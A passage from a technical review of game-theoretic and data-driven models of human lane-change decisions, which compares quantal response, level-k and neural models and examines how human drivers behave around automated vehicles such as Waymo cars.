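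A driving simulator study could better distinguish these limits by speeding up the follower at different moments in the same encounter. If evidence accumulates, a late speed increase should have less effect than an early one. If drivers satisfice, small increases should have no effect, but slightly larger ones should cause a sudden change of plan. This threshold should differ between drivers but stay fairly stable for each one. Eye tracking would identify inattention, because the response would depend on whether the driver had looked in the mirror since the follower sped up.

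Testing prospect theory requires a different experiment, in which the researcher sets a known chance that the follower refuses to yield and varies it from rare to common while keeping everything else the same. All of these experiments require many trials with each driver. De Roodt proposes repeated measurements on a test track, which would show how much the same driver varies from one lane change to the next.

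## Which model predicts real drivers best?

No model predicts real drivers best on every dataset. When researchers test models on the same recordings, the ranking changes with the road, the manoeuvre and how they score the predictions.

### Keeping score

The most common score is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. It is misleading when drivers make one choice much more often than the other. Suppose a recording contains 1,000 moments at which drivers could change lane, and they stay in lane at 900 of them. A model that always predicts "stay" is right 90% of the time without using any information about the traffic. That 90% is the base rate, and a model's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the base rate.

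Precision and recall show how well a model predicts the rarer choice. Precision is the share of predicted lane changes that really happen, and recall is the share of real lane changes that the model predicts. If a model predicts 120 lane changes in this recording and 60 of them happen, its precision is 50% and its recall is 60%. It makes 60 false alarms and misses 40 lane changes, so its accuracy is 90%, the same as that of a model that always predicts "stay".

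All three scores require a yes-or-no prediction, but a QRE model gives a probability. Log-likelihood, which calibration maximises, scores the probabilities directly. It is easiest to read as an average per decision, with values closer to zero being better. A model that gives every driver in the example a 10% chance of changing lane scores −0.33. One that gives 40% to the drivers who changed and 5% to those who stayed scores −0.14. Neither model gives any driver more than a 50% chance of changing lane, so both have an accuracy of 90% and a recall of zero. Log-likelihood suits background traffic better than accuracy does, because simulations usually draw drivers' actions from these probabilities.

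### Turns at junctions

One of the broadest comparisons covers turns at a junction rather than lane changes. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games Under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2021) tested 25 models on drone video of 3,649 vehicles at a busy junction in Waterloo, Canada. In each model, drivers first choose a manoeuvre, such as waiting or turning, and then a path and speed.

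The models belong to three families:

- **Level-0.** Drivers ignore what others want. They pick the action with the best possible outcome, or the one whose worst outcome is least bad.
- **Quantal level-1.** Some drivers are level-0, and the rest respond to others whom they assume to be level-0.
- **Nash with errors.** Drivers aim for a Nash equilibrium but sometimes miss it. Unlike in QRE, they do not allow for each other's mistakes.

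All three use a logit rule.

Nash with errors fitted best and generally gave the highest log-likelihood on test data over 30 random splits. But one version of it, in which drivers imagine only one typical path for each manoeuvre the other vehicle might make, predicted worst of all 25 models. In the better versions, drivers imagine several paths for each manoeuvre, including extreme or randomly varied ones. The choice of imagined paths therefore mattered at least as much as the equilibrium concept.

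The driving situation affected λ even more than the choice of model did. Sarkar and Czarnecki used the same payoff formula throughout, so their values of λ are easier to compare than values from different papers. For drivers preparing to turn left, the average λ ranged from 12.5 to 27.7 across the 25 models, a factor of about two. The model with the value of 27.7 had an average λ of 386 for drivers carrying out a right turn, about 14 times as high. The best model also varied with the situation. For drivers who accelerated or braked hard, a level-0 model had the highest λ.

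*Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) added a German dataset and compared the models by "match rate", the share of encounters in which the driver's action was among those the model allows.

| Model | Canada, left turns | Canada, right turns | Germany, left turns | Germany, right turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait if waiting is safe enough | 82% | 91% | 92% | 82% |
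| Equilibrium with satisficing on safety | 69% | 90% | 70% | 53% |
| Level-1, responding to simple rules | 55% | 65% | 51% | 53% |
| Quantal level-k, λ = 1 | 18% | 43% | 38% | 44% |

The simplest rule scores highest, but much of its score comes from the base rate, because turning drivers usually have to give way. The opposite rule, "go if going is safe enough", matched all the remaining drivers. Sarkar and colleagues take this as evidence that such rules suit human driving. But together the two rules allow every observed choice, so the pair cannot predict which choice a driver will make.

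Match rate is also a generous measure for most of the models, which count as matching if at least one level of concern for safety, on a scale from −1 to 1, would produce the observed action. The satisficing equilibrium needed average levels between −0.84 and −0.94, which describes drivers who hardly care about safety. The test was stricter for the quantal model, which counted as matching only if it gave the observed action a probability of at least 50%, with values of λ taken from an earlier paper.

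### Cut-ins on German motorways

The most direct comparison for discretionary lane changes is Song's *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, which compares four new models with a rebuilt version of the 2022 QRE model by Wang, Li and colleagues. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the payoffs that could explain recorded behaviour. The researcher lists features that might matter to drivers, such as gaps and speeds, and a program finds the feature weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

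Song searched the highD recordings for situations in which a driver could cut into a tight gap. The follower had to be 1 to 4.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead of it, and its speed had to differ from the lane changer's by 0.9 to 8.9 m/s. A situation counted as a cut-in if the driver completed the lane change within three seconds of these conditions ending. Of the 880,545 samples, 21.5% were cut-ins.

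| Model | Accuracy | Cut-in precision | Cut-in recall | Stay recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "stay" | 78.5% | none predicted | 0% | 100% |
| 2022 QRE model | 59.8% | 4.4% | 39.0% | 74.3% |
| Base: current gaps and speeds | 75.1% | 46.7% | 33.4% | 90.1% |
| Enhanced: adds danger levels and combined effects | 76.4% | 51.0% | 24.0% | 94.3% |
| Advanced: adds the last half-second | 72.1% | 42.0% | 49.0% | 83.1% |
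| Hybrid: adds simulated outcomes | 66.4% | 5.3% | 26.0% | 88.2% |

All five models are less accurate than always predicting "stay". Song attributes this to the training procedure, which gives cut-ins extra weight so that the models detect them. The Enhanced model detects a quarter of all cut-ins, and about half of the cut-ins it predicts happen. The Advanced model detects half of all cut-ins, but 42% of the cut-ins it predicts happen.

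The gap between the new models and the QRE model is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the QRE model's reported precision of 4.4% is inconsistent with the other figures. If 21.5% of samples are cut-ins, a model that detects 39.0% of them and wrongly flags 25.7% of the stays should have a precision of about 29%. The Enhanced model would then be less than twice as precise as the QRE model, whereas Song reports that it is more than eleven times as precise. The Hybrid model's reported precision of 5.3% has the same problem, since its other figures imply about 38%.

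In Song's test, the QRE model had a precision of 29%, far worse than the 91.5% accuracy its developers reported on NGSIM would suggest. But the two tests used different roads, and Song's included only tight gaps, where drivers' choices are harder to predict.

Song reads the fitted weights as drivers' priorities, but the fitting procedure kept every weight between −2 and 2. The Base model's weights for safety when cutting in, and for comfort and efficiency when staying, all came out at exactly 2.000. The procedure would have set them higher without the limit, so their relative sizes are weak evidence of what drivers care about most.

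### Nash equilibrium without errors

In *Estimating the Social Gap with A Game Theory Model of Lane Changing*, Ji and Levinson (2020) tested a Nash model with no error term on 744 cases from the NGSIM recording of US Highway 101. Each driver in the model weighs the expected cost of a crash against lost time, valued at $25 an hour. The model predicts that nearly all lane changers go ahead and hardly any followers yield. In the recording, typically about 74% of lane changers went ahead and 12% of followers yielded.

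On a scale where 0 is a correct prediction and 1 a wrong one, the game's average error was 0.27 for lane changers and 0.30 for followers. If the 74% and 12% are shares of drivers, the game predicts no better than the base rates, since always predicting "change" would give an error of 0.26 and always predicting "does not yield" would give 0.12.

Another weakness is that Ji and Levinson label each driver's choice based on strong acceleration or braking, which NGSIM measures poorly. They also assume that every driver values time and safety equally and expects the same severity of injury.

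They use simulation to compare Nash play, which they call "user-optimal", with "social-optimal" play, in which the two drivers choose the actions with the lowest combined cost. They checked only the Nash version against real drivers. In one simulated case, the lane changer was travelling at 72 km/h and the other car at 54 km/h. When they started between 19.2 and 22.8 metres apart, Nash play saved the lane changer money but raised the combined cost. At longer distances, drivers did the same thing under both kinds of play, so recordings of lane changes with plenty of room cannot be used to tell which kind real drivers follow.

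### The classifier with 98.66% accuracy

Neural networks can predict lane changes without any theory of how drivers decide. In *A Learning-Based Discretionary Lane-Change Decision-Making Model with Driving Style Awareness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained one on the highD dataset, in which they counted 9,249 discretionary lane changes. The network uses two seconds of movement data from the driver's car and up to seven surrounding vehicles to predict "keep", "left" or "right". It was 98.66% accurate and detected about 97% of lane changes in each direction.

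The accuracy figures for each choice imply that about 88% of the test cases were "keep", so the network is clearly more accurate than always predicting "keep". But lane changes are much rarer on the road than in this test. About one in twelve vehicles in highD changes lanes, and a car at 108 km/h is in view for about 14 seconds, so only about 1% of two-second periods lead up to a lane change. The network wrongly predicts a lane change in 1.09% of "keep" cases. If it ran continuously at that error rate, roughly half of its predicted lane changes would be false alarms.

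The network may also be detecting lane changes that have already begun. Zhang and colleagues describe driving style using a vehicle's recent movement, including its sideways position, speed and acceleration. They cannot observe the moment of decision, so they place it one second before the manoeuvre visibly starts. If their method detects that start late, the input data may already show the car drifting towards the next lane.

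The results are consistent with this. Accuracy fell to 87.54%, about the same as always predicting "keep", when the network lacked the driver's own recent movement, but only to 95.12% when it lacked the surrounding vehicles' movement. The full network never misclassified a left change as a right one or vice versa, whereas the version without the driver's own movement sometimes did. Differences in driving style could also explain part of the drop to 87.54%, because a driver's recent movement may reveal style too.

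An automated vehicle could use such a network to detect when the car beside it is about to move over. The 98.66% result does not show that the network captures why drivers change lanes, or that it could predict how they would respond to a follower who behaves unusually. It also doesn't show whether a neural network would predict Song's cut-ins better than QRE, because those cases are harder and labelled differently.

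### Results across datasets

Models based on psychology may have an advantage in unusual situations. *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) tested one such model on left turns, roundabout entries and crossings. In the model, drivers perceive others with error, gather evidence over time and consider what the other driver wants. The study compared it with logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, and Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts paths.

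On randomly chosen test cases, no model was consistently best at predicting who would go first. Schumann and colleagues then made the test harder by leaving the smallest accepted gaps and the largest rejected ones out of the training data. The psychological model did better than logistic regression in six of eight comparisons and worse in none. It did worse than Trajectron++ in two comparisons and better in none, but Trajectron++, a neural network, had more detailed information about positions.

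They also tried a version in which the other driver holds a constant speed. In the hard cases, this version did better than the interactive one in 22% of comparisons and worse in 7%. So the psychological model's advantage over logistic regression did not depend on modelling the two drivers as reasoning about each other.

No neural network is consistently the best either. *Smooth-Trajectron++* (2023) compared a modified Trajectron++ with the original on highD lane changes and found that the modified version performed better in some tests and worse in others.

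One reason may be that encounters differ in structure. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) measured which vehicle changed its speed first in six datasets. Its "merging" category covers vehicles moving towards another vehicle's lane.

| Merging encounters | Both change within 0.4 seconds | One clearly changes first | Only one changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| highD (63) | 44% | 48% | 8% |
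| Waymo (1,996) | 52% | 41% | 6% |

A game with simultaneous moves, such as QRE, seems to suit some of these encounters, and a leader–follower game seems to suit others. But timing is indirect evidence, because two drivers may slow down together in response to a brake light ahead. Li, Nie and colleagues stress that their measurements do not show how drivers decide.

### Rationality or payoffs?

The evidence so far suggests that payoffs affect prediction more than the treatment of rationality does. All five models in Song's comparison use logit choice, and the 2022 model treats rationality in more detail because its λ changes over time. In the Base, Enhanced and Advanced models, λ is fixed and the follower's response has no effect on the predicted cut-in. These three still did better than the 2022 model, so their advantage must come from the payoffs or the training procedure.

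Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, tested the payoffs more directly by estimating from three datasets how drivers weigh safety against progress in different situations. Learning these weights from data significantly improved predictions under every model of drivers' reasoning they tried.

One of their examples shows how a wrong payoff can look like irrationality. A driver wants to turn right while another car approaches and speeds up. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, while turning scores −0.9 for safety and 1 for progress. If the two weights add up to 1, waiting is better when the weight on safety is above about 0.39. Suppose a driver who gives safety a weight of 0.3 turns. A researcher who assumes a weight of 0.5 will record a mistake and estimate a lower λ, although turning was the better option by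 the driver's own weights.

This could also explain why λ varied so much around the junction in Waterloo. Sarkar and Czarnecki set the payoff weights by hand and kept them the same everywhere, with half the total weight on giving way to pedestrians. Drivers' real priorities may differ between the two turns. Sarkar and Czarnecki suggest learning the weights from data next.

Payoffs can also be too flexible to predict what drivers will do. In the right-turn example, each choice is optimal under some weight, so a researcher who fits a separate weight to each driver can explain every choice without being able to predict any. Sarkar and colleagues avoid this by first predicting the weight from the situation, such as the driver's speed, and then predicting the choice.

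None of these studies separates the effect of richer payoffs from that of QRE's mutual expectations in discretionary lane changes. Doing so would require fitting simple and rich payoffs, each with and without those expectations, and testing all four combinations on the same unseen drivers. Song's models come closest, but they differ in their payoffs, their treatment of the follower and their training procedure all at once.

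## Do people drive differently when the other car is automated?

People probably do drive differently around automated cars, but the evidence about lane changes is limited and does not show what changes in the driver. Researchers have fitted most lane-change models to data on people driving among other people. Testers who use these models to simulate the traffic around an automated car therefore assume that people treat it like any other car.

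The QRE example of the car behind the truck shows how wrong that assumption could be. With λ = 1, followers yielded 35% of the time, so changing lane had an expected payoff of −1.9 and the lane changer moved 13% of the time. If the follower is an automated car and the lane changer is certain that it will yield, the expected payoff rises to 2 and the chance of moving rises to 88%. This increase comes entirely from the lane changer's belief about the follower, since the driver's payoffs and λ are the same.

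### Small experiments with real cars

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports a field test with 18 drivers on a straight road in the Netherlands. Each driver met the same Toyota Prius ten times. In some runs it carried a fake laser scanner and a sticker reading "Self-driving", but the same professional drove it by hand every time and tried to keep the driving the same. As the Prius approached at 40 km/h, the participant waited beside the road and lowered a hand to mark the last moment they would still pull out in front of it. Drivers indicated significantly smaller gaps when the car looked automated. But nobody pulled out at that moment, so the gesture shows only what drivers thought they would do.

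Participants then followed the Prius and overtook it when it slowed down. They followed at much the same distance whether or not the car looked automated. Moving back in ahead of the Prius is the part of the test most like a lane change in front of a follower. Participants left an average gap of 1.7 seconds in front of the "automated" Prius, and 1.3 seconds after reading a short text that praised its safety. At 40 km/h, this shortens the gap from about 19 metres to 14. A text warning that the car might misjudge its surroundings made no significant difference, perhaps because participants could see a person in the driver's seat. All 18 participants were men, and 12 worked in science, technology or engineering.

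Other field tests are smaller still and cover only car following. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*, had 10 drivers follow an automated car and a human-driven one, in 14 runs each. They found a difference only when the automated car was recognisable. Some drivers then trusted it more than a human-driven car, some trusted it less, and the rest drove as usual. An average over all ten would hide much of these differences. Soni and colleagues list two American tests with nine drivers each, and both found slightly shorter headways behind an automated car.

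Zhang and Talebpour (2024), in *Characterizing Human–Automated Vehicle Interactions*, found that the Intelligent Driver Model could not reproduce how people's driving changed behind an automated vehicle. A version of the model with random variation did better, and it showed less uncertainty in people's driving when the vehicle ahead was automated. An automated vehicle that drives more steadily than a person would is also easier to follow steadily, so this result need not mean that people think more carefully behind one.

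Drivers' behaviour may depend as much on what they have heard about automated cars as on recognising one. In the overtaking experiment of *In the driver's mind* (2024), participants knew whether the oncoming car was automated but had not been told how it would behave. They overtook in the same way in both cases. According to the paper, earlier studies of gap acceptance found differences only when participants had been told how the automated car behaved. The Dutch field test fits this pattern only partly, because its participants indicated smaller gaps even before reading anything about the car's behaviour.

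People also respond to how the automated car drives. In the simulator study *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026), they accelerated differently depending on whether the automated car yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. Few experiments include an automated car that responds to the participant. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) criticises the field for relying on "dummy" automated cars that follow a fixed program. It adds that a disguised human driver, as in the Dutch test, does not show participants how a real automated car behaves.

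Little of this work covers lane changes. Soni and colleagues describe one simulator study in which 51 drivers shared a motorway with platoons of automated vehicles. Drivers accepted shorter gaps when changing lanes if the platoons had a lane to themselves than if the platoons mixed with other traffic or were absent. At on-ramps, the gaps were up to 12.7% shorter.

### 7,636 lane changes in the Waymo recordings

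In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) identified 7,636 lane changes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recordings of ordinary traffic. Each had both a follower and a vehicle ahead in the target lane. A Waymo car was the lane changer in 533 cases and the follower in 1,706. In the other 5,397, humans drove both the lane-changing car and the follower. The roads were mostly urban, and the researchers did not separate discretionary lane changes from mandatory ones when selecting them.

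Every case is a completed lane change, so the study cannot show whether people change lanes more often in front of automated cars. It examines how the two drivers behaved during the lane change. The researchers used k-means clustering, which sorts cases into a chosen number of groups so that each case lies close to the average of its group. They made two groups of lane changers, based on ten measurements, and two groups of followers, based on four. They named one group in each pair "cooperative" and the other "defective".

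Cooperative lane changers took 4.6 seconds on average, crossed the line at a shallow angle and gained no speed. Defective lane changers took 3.6 seconds, crossed it at a sharper angle and gained 1.4 m/s. Cooperative followers lost 5 m/s on average and braked at up to 3 m/s², while defective followers gained 1.5 m/s.

By this definition, 69.0% of automated lane changers cooperated, compared with 57.9% of human ones. Among followers, the shares were 33.1% and 26.1%. The published counts also show how human drivers' behaviour varied with the type of car they faced:

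| | Cooperative when facing a human driver | Cooperative when facing an automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Human lane changers | 56.9% | 61.4% |
| Human followers | 25.5% | 32.5% |

So people were somewhat more cooperative towards automated cars in both roles. The differences were 4.5 and 7 percentage points, which would be unlikely to arise by chance if the cases are independent.

However, the measurements don't show that a "cooperative" follower is actually cooperating. A follower who loses 5 m/s may be making room, but may also be stopping for a red light or braking because another car has cut in. The fitted payoffs suggest that some of the braking is forced. In one example from Chung and colleagues, a human follower facing a defective lane changer gets a payoff of 2.08 for slowing down and 0 for not slowing down, so the follower seems to slow down more out of necessity than goodwill.

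Some of the additional "cooperation" towards Waymo's cars could also be nervousness, since a slow, shallow lane change can reflect either. Soni and colleagues cite simulator studies in which people took longer to change lane near platoons of automated vehicles, apparently because they found it stressful.

### Are people more rational towards automated cars?

Chung and colleagues next fitted a QRE model to predict whether each driver would cooperate, using eleven measurements from just before the lane change, such as speeds and gaps. Each driver has a payoff for each combination of cooperation and defection. They fixed the payoff when both defect at zero and modelled each of the others as a weighted sum of the eleven measurements plus a constant. They estimated separate weights for each role and each type of opponent, 216 in all, together with six values of λ.

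The model predicted the joint outcome moderately well on test data. Its macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the four outcomes and averages the results, was 0.48. The reported recall figures imply that about 53% of its predictions were correct, compared with 40% for always predicting the most common outcome, a cooperative lane changer with a defective follower. The researchers attribute the modest score to the four categories overlapping more than "change" and "stay" do.

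These are the fitted values of λ:

| Driver | Facing | Cases | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated lane changer | human | 533 | 1.82 |
| Human lane changer | automated car | 1,706 | 1.54 |
| Human lane changer | human | 5,397 | 1.23 |
| Human follower | automated car | 533 | 2.35 |
| Automated follower | human | 1,706 | 2.18 |
| Human follower | human | 5,397 | 1.87 |

In both roles, λ is higher for people facing an automated car than for people facing another person. Chung and colleagues read λ as the degree of rationality and conclude that people behave more predictably towards automated cars. The equations in the paper do not support drawing this conclusion from λ, although the idea is plausible, since a predictable opponent makes it easier to know what to do.

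Recorded choices determine only the product of λ and the payoffs, so λ can be compared between two groups only if both have the same payoffs. Here each group has its own payoff weights as well as its own λ. The λ values of 1.54 and 1.23 therefore don't show which group chose more consistently.

The fitting procedure adds a second difficulty. To prevent overfitting, it maximises the log-likelihood minus a penalty,

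> 0.1 × (sum of the absolute sizes of the 216 payoff weights)

The penalty applies to the payoff weights but not to λ. If λ for human lane changers facing automated cars rises from 1.54 to 10 and their payoff weights shrink by a factor of 6.5, every predicted probability stays the same. The penalty on those weights falls by about 85%, so the solution scores better. The same is true for the other five groups, so the best solution has all six values of λ at 10, the highest value the researchers allowed.

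The reported values lie between 1.2 and 2.4, so something other than the stated objective must have determined them. The program may have stopped before reaching the best solution, or the code may differ from the printed equations.

Another number in the paper suggests that the program stopped early. Chung and colleagues report a log-likelihood of −10,542 for a comparison model whose payoffs contain only constants. This is hardly better than the −10,586 from tossing a coin for every decision. Constants are enough to reproduce the overall shares of cooperation, which would give about −9,680. The full model reaches −7,521, so it still improves on the constants-only model, but by less than the paper reports.

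If the program stopped early, each λ partly reflects its starting value and how far the program moved it. In both roles, λ rises as the number of cases falls. Overfitting could produce this pattern, because a model with 36 payoff weights per group can fit 533 cases more closely than it can fit 5,397, which makes the smaller group look more predictable than it is. With only three groups in each role, the pattern could also be a coincidence.

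The recordings could still support a fairer test, in which human lane changers have the same payoff weights for both kinds of follower and only λ differs. If that model predicted new cases as well as the one with separate weights, a higher λ towards automated cars would mean more consistent choices. A simpler check would be to compare how well the existing model predicts unseen human drivers in each group, relative to that group's base rate. Chung and colleagues report prediction scores only for all groups together.

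Even a reliable difference in λ could come from the payoff formula, as in the earlier models, or from drivers' mistaken beliefs about how the automated car will behave. Few drivers had met many Waymo cars when the company made these recordings, so QRE's assumption that drivers have correct expectations is less plausible here than for encounters between people.

### Social dilemmas

Chung and colleagues also used the payoffs to look for social dilemmas, situations in which both drivers would do well to cooperate but at least one has a reason not to. They judged each case separately for each driver. Mutual cooperation had to be better for that driver than mutual defection, than cooperating while the other defects, and than an even chance of exploiting the other driver or being exploited.

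The driver must then have a motive to defect, which can be greed, fear or both. Greed means that defecting gives the driver a better outcome than cooperating when the other driver cooperates, and fear means that it does so when the other driver defects. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if both motives are present, a Stag Hunt if only fear is, and a Chicken Game if only greed is.

The lane changer faced a dilemma in about 4% of cases and the follower in 11%, and Chicken Games were rare. Human followers faced a dilemma in 17% of encounters with an automated lane changer, compared with 9% of encounters with a human one. Both drivers faced a dilemma at once in only 33 of the 7,636 cases, all of them between two human drivers.

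These percentages are less solid than they look, because recorded choices cannot determine whether mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. One of the paper's examples gives these payoffs for a human lane changer facing a human follower:

| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Lane changer cooperates** | −0.03 | −0.14 |
| **Lane changer defects** | −0.43 | 0 |

This is not a dilemma, since mutual cooperation yields −0.03 and mutual defection yields 0. Adding 0.5 to both payoffs in the column where the follower cooperates raises the payoff for mutual cooperation to 0.47 and turns the case into a Stag Hunt. But the model still predicts the same behaviour, because the advantage of cooperating over defecting stays the same whatever the lane changer expects.

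The penalty hardly limits such shifts. Adding 0.5 to the two constants behind these payoffs would change the penalty by at most 0.1, which is tiny beside a log-likelihood of −7,521. The data provide evidence of greed and fear, because both depend only on payoff differences that affect choice, but not that 4% or 11% of lane changes are dilemmas.

Chung and colleagues used the same payoffs to simulate how cooperation might spread among 400 vehicles on a grid, where each vehicle tended to copy neighbours of its own type that had higher payoffs. Overall cooperation rose whether 20%, 50% or 80% of the vehicles were automated. This result depends on the uncertain payoffs and on a guess about how automated cars treat one another, since the recordings contain no encounters between them.

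### Limits of the recordings

Chung and colleagues warn that their study is about method and that they do not want to draw conclusions from the Waymo dataset, because of its inaccuracies. All three had examined these inaccuracies with other researchers in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which compared the dataset with helicopter video of driverless taxis in Phoenix from January 2023.

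The Waymo recordings come in 20-second clips, too short to show how drivers adapt over a longer stretch of traffic. The software that located each vehicle used later frames as well as earlier ones, which smooths the movements and can hide sudden braking. This matters for the clustering of followers, which relies partly on their hardest braking. The dataset has also not changed since 2021, so the Waymo cars in it mostly run software from before then.

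Short headways and sharp braking were rarer in the dataset than in Phoenix. Lane changes by the Phoenix taxis also differed more from those in the dataset than the dataset's lane changes differed from one another. But the comparison used only 13 lane changes from Phoenix and 200 from the dataset. The significance test treats the 2,600 resulting pairs as separate observations, although they all involve the same 13 Phoenix manoeuvres, so it probably overstates the certainty. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the software, roads and recording methods differed. All the lane changes they compared were made by automated cars, so the comparison does not directly test how well the dataset captures human ones.

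### Do drivers take advantage of cautious cars?

Some drivers may cut in front of an automated car more boldly if they expect it to give way. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for this in the same Waymo dataset. They found 706 cut-ins by human drivers ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of other human-driven vehicles nearby.

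| | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of a human-driven vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.6 m | 9.6 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The typical gap was 2 metres shorter in front of the automated car, but very short gaps were less common. Among cases in which the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the median gap was 7.5 metres in front of the automated car and 9.3 metres in front of human-driven vehicles, so the difference in speed does not explain the shorter typical gap.

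Alhuraish and colleagues suggest two explanations. Drivers may deliberately exploit an automated car because they know it will not close the gap, or they may have learned, correctly, that it brakes smoothly and reliably, so a shorter gap is safe enough. In a QRE model, either explanation would appear as a stronger belief that the follower will yield, with no change in λ.

They see the speed difference as support for exploitation, but it is evidence against it. Cars cutting in were typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car, compared with 3.8 km/h faster than human-driven vehicles. A car that is faster than the one behind it pulls away after the lane change, so its driver needs a smaller gap to begin with. The shorter gaps may therefore be no more dangerous than the longer ones.

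Some of the measurements also look wrong. For lane changes in front of the Waymo car, the median smallest distance during the lane change is 12.1 metres, although it should not exceed the median gap at entry, which is 7.6 metres. The difference is about a car's length, so the researchers may have measured one distance between bumpers and the other between the cars' centres. The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, barely above their 0.5-second minimum. This is very short compared with the averages of 3.6 and 4.6 seconds that Chung and colleagues found for the whole manoeuvre, even if it counts only the time after the car crosses into the new lane.

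Drivers may also be responding to how the automated car drives. Alhuraish and colleagues note that it keeps a larger distance from the vehicle ahead, which may create openings that human-driven vehicles do not offer. To separate this effect from a change in drivers' attitudes, researchers would have to compare drivers who had the same space available, including those who chose not to cut in.

The shorter gaps are compatible with the more cooperative lane changes in the other study. The ten measurements used to cluster lane changers do not include the gap to the follower, so a driver who moves gently into a small gap can count as cooperative.

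Some drivers also say that they exploit these cars. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* quotes a driver who goes first at stop signs even when it is the Waymo car's turn, because she knows it will stop. This is one person's account and concerns junctions, but the same reasoning would apply to a lane change.

That reasoning depends on the car staying cautious. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes two Waymo cars changing lanes together in a San Francisco tunnel, which surprised a driver behind them who had never seen anyone do so there. Wilkins reports in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively* that Waymo has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Drivers who learn that a Waymo car may hold its speed have less reason to pull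 out in front of it. The motion dataset contains no driving recorded after this change, so a model fitted to it could make simulated drivers too bold around today's cars.

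## What happens when an automated vehicle is tested among imperfect drivers?

An automated vehicle that looks safe among simple simulated drivers can look dangerous among drivers who misjudge each other. Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016) gave an early and complete demonstration of this in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, using simulated drivers with level-k reasoning. The two controllers they tested are long out of date, but later researchers have kept building on their method.

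### Level-k reasoning

In a level-k model, a level-0 driver follows a simple rule and ignores what others might do. A level-1 driver assumes that everyone else is level-0 and chooses the best response. A level-2 driver assumes that everyone else is level-1, and so on. Unlike in QRE, drivers' expectations can be wrong, and they often are when drivers meet someone who is not one level below them.

In the QRE example of the car behind the truck, pulling out was worthwhile only if the follower yielded, and yielding was worthwhile only if the lane changer pulled out. Suppose level-0 lane changers pull out without looking and level-0 followers hold their speed.

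| Level | Lane changer | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | changes | refuses |
| 1 | stays, expecting a refusal | yields, expecting the car to pull out |
| 2 | changes, expecting the follower to yield | refuses, expecting the car to stay |

A level-1 driver and a level-2 driver interact without conflict. Two level-2 drivers conflict because each expects the other to give way. When both drivers are level-1, the follower slows down for a car that never changes lanes, so a chance to change lanes is wasted.

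These predictions depend heavily on the level-0 rule. If level-0 lane changers stay in their lane instead, the follower has no reason to yield, and drivers at every level choose "stay, refuse".

Level-k is attractive for simulation because it doesn't require solving for an equilibrium. The program works out one driver's best response to behaviour it has already fixed, then moves up a level. This remains practical with dozens of vehicles.

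### Drivers who see "close", "nominal" and "far"

Li and colleagues simulated a three-lane highway on which all vehicles travel in the same direction at 62 to 98 km/h. Each driver observes up to five other cars: the one ahead and the nearest ones in front and behind in each neighbouring lane. The driver sees only whether each car is close (up to 21 metres), nominal (21 to 42 metres) or far, and whether it is approaching, keeping its distance or moving away. The driver cannot see anything beyond 63 metres. Including the driver's own lane, there are 3¹¹, or 177,147, possible observations.

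These categories group together situations that differ in ways that matter for a lane change. A follower 41 metres back and closing at 1 m/s falls into the same category as one 22 metres back and closing at 10 m/s, although the second will draw level in just over two seconds. A driver who treats them alike will be either too cautious with the first or too bold with the second.

The driver has seven actions: keep going, speed up or slow down at 2.5 m/s², do either at 5 m/s², or move one lane left or right. Changing lanes takes two seconds. The simulator forbids moving into a lane where a car is alongside, or close and approaching. At each step the driver receives

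> reward = 10,000c + 5v + h + e

The first term, c, penalises safety violations. Every car has a safety zone, a box 6 metres long and 2 metres wide, and c is −1 when the car's zone overlaps another car's and 0 otherwise. The speed term v runs from −2 at 62 km/h to 2 at 98 km/h. The headway term h is −1, 0 or 1 when the car ahead is close, nominal or far. The effort term e is 0 for continuing unchanged, −5 for hard braking or acceleration, and −1 for anything else. One safety violation carries the same penalty as driving at 80 km/h instead of 98 for a thousand steps.

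Level-0 drivers slow down if the car ahead is at a nominal distance and approaching, or close and keeping its distance. They brake hard if it is close and approaching, and otherwise hold their speed. They never change lanes or speed up.

Li and colleagues obtained the higher levels by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. They placed one learner among level-0 drivers, with all seven of its actions equally likely at first. Training repeatedly raised the probability of whichever action had brought the most reward in each situation. Once the average reward stopped changing, the learner had become a level-1 driver. They then filled the road with copies of it and trained a new learner among them to get level 2. They stopped at level 2 because laboratory studies rarely find people who reason at level 3. In situations too rare for the program to learn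 from, drivers follow the level-0 rule.

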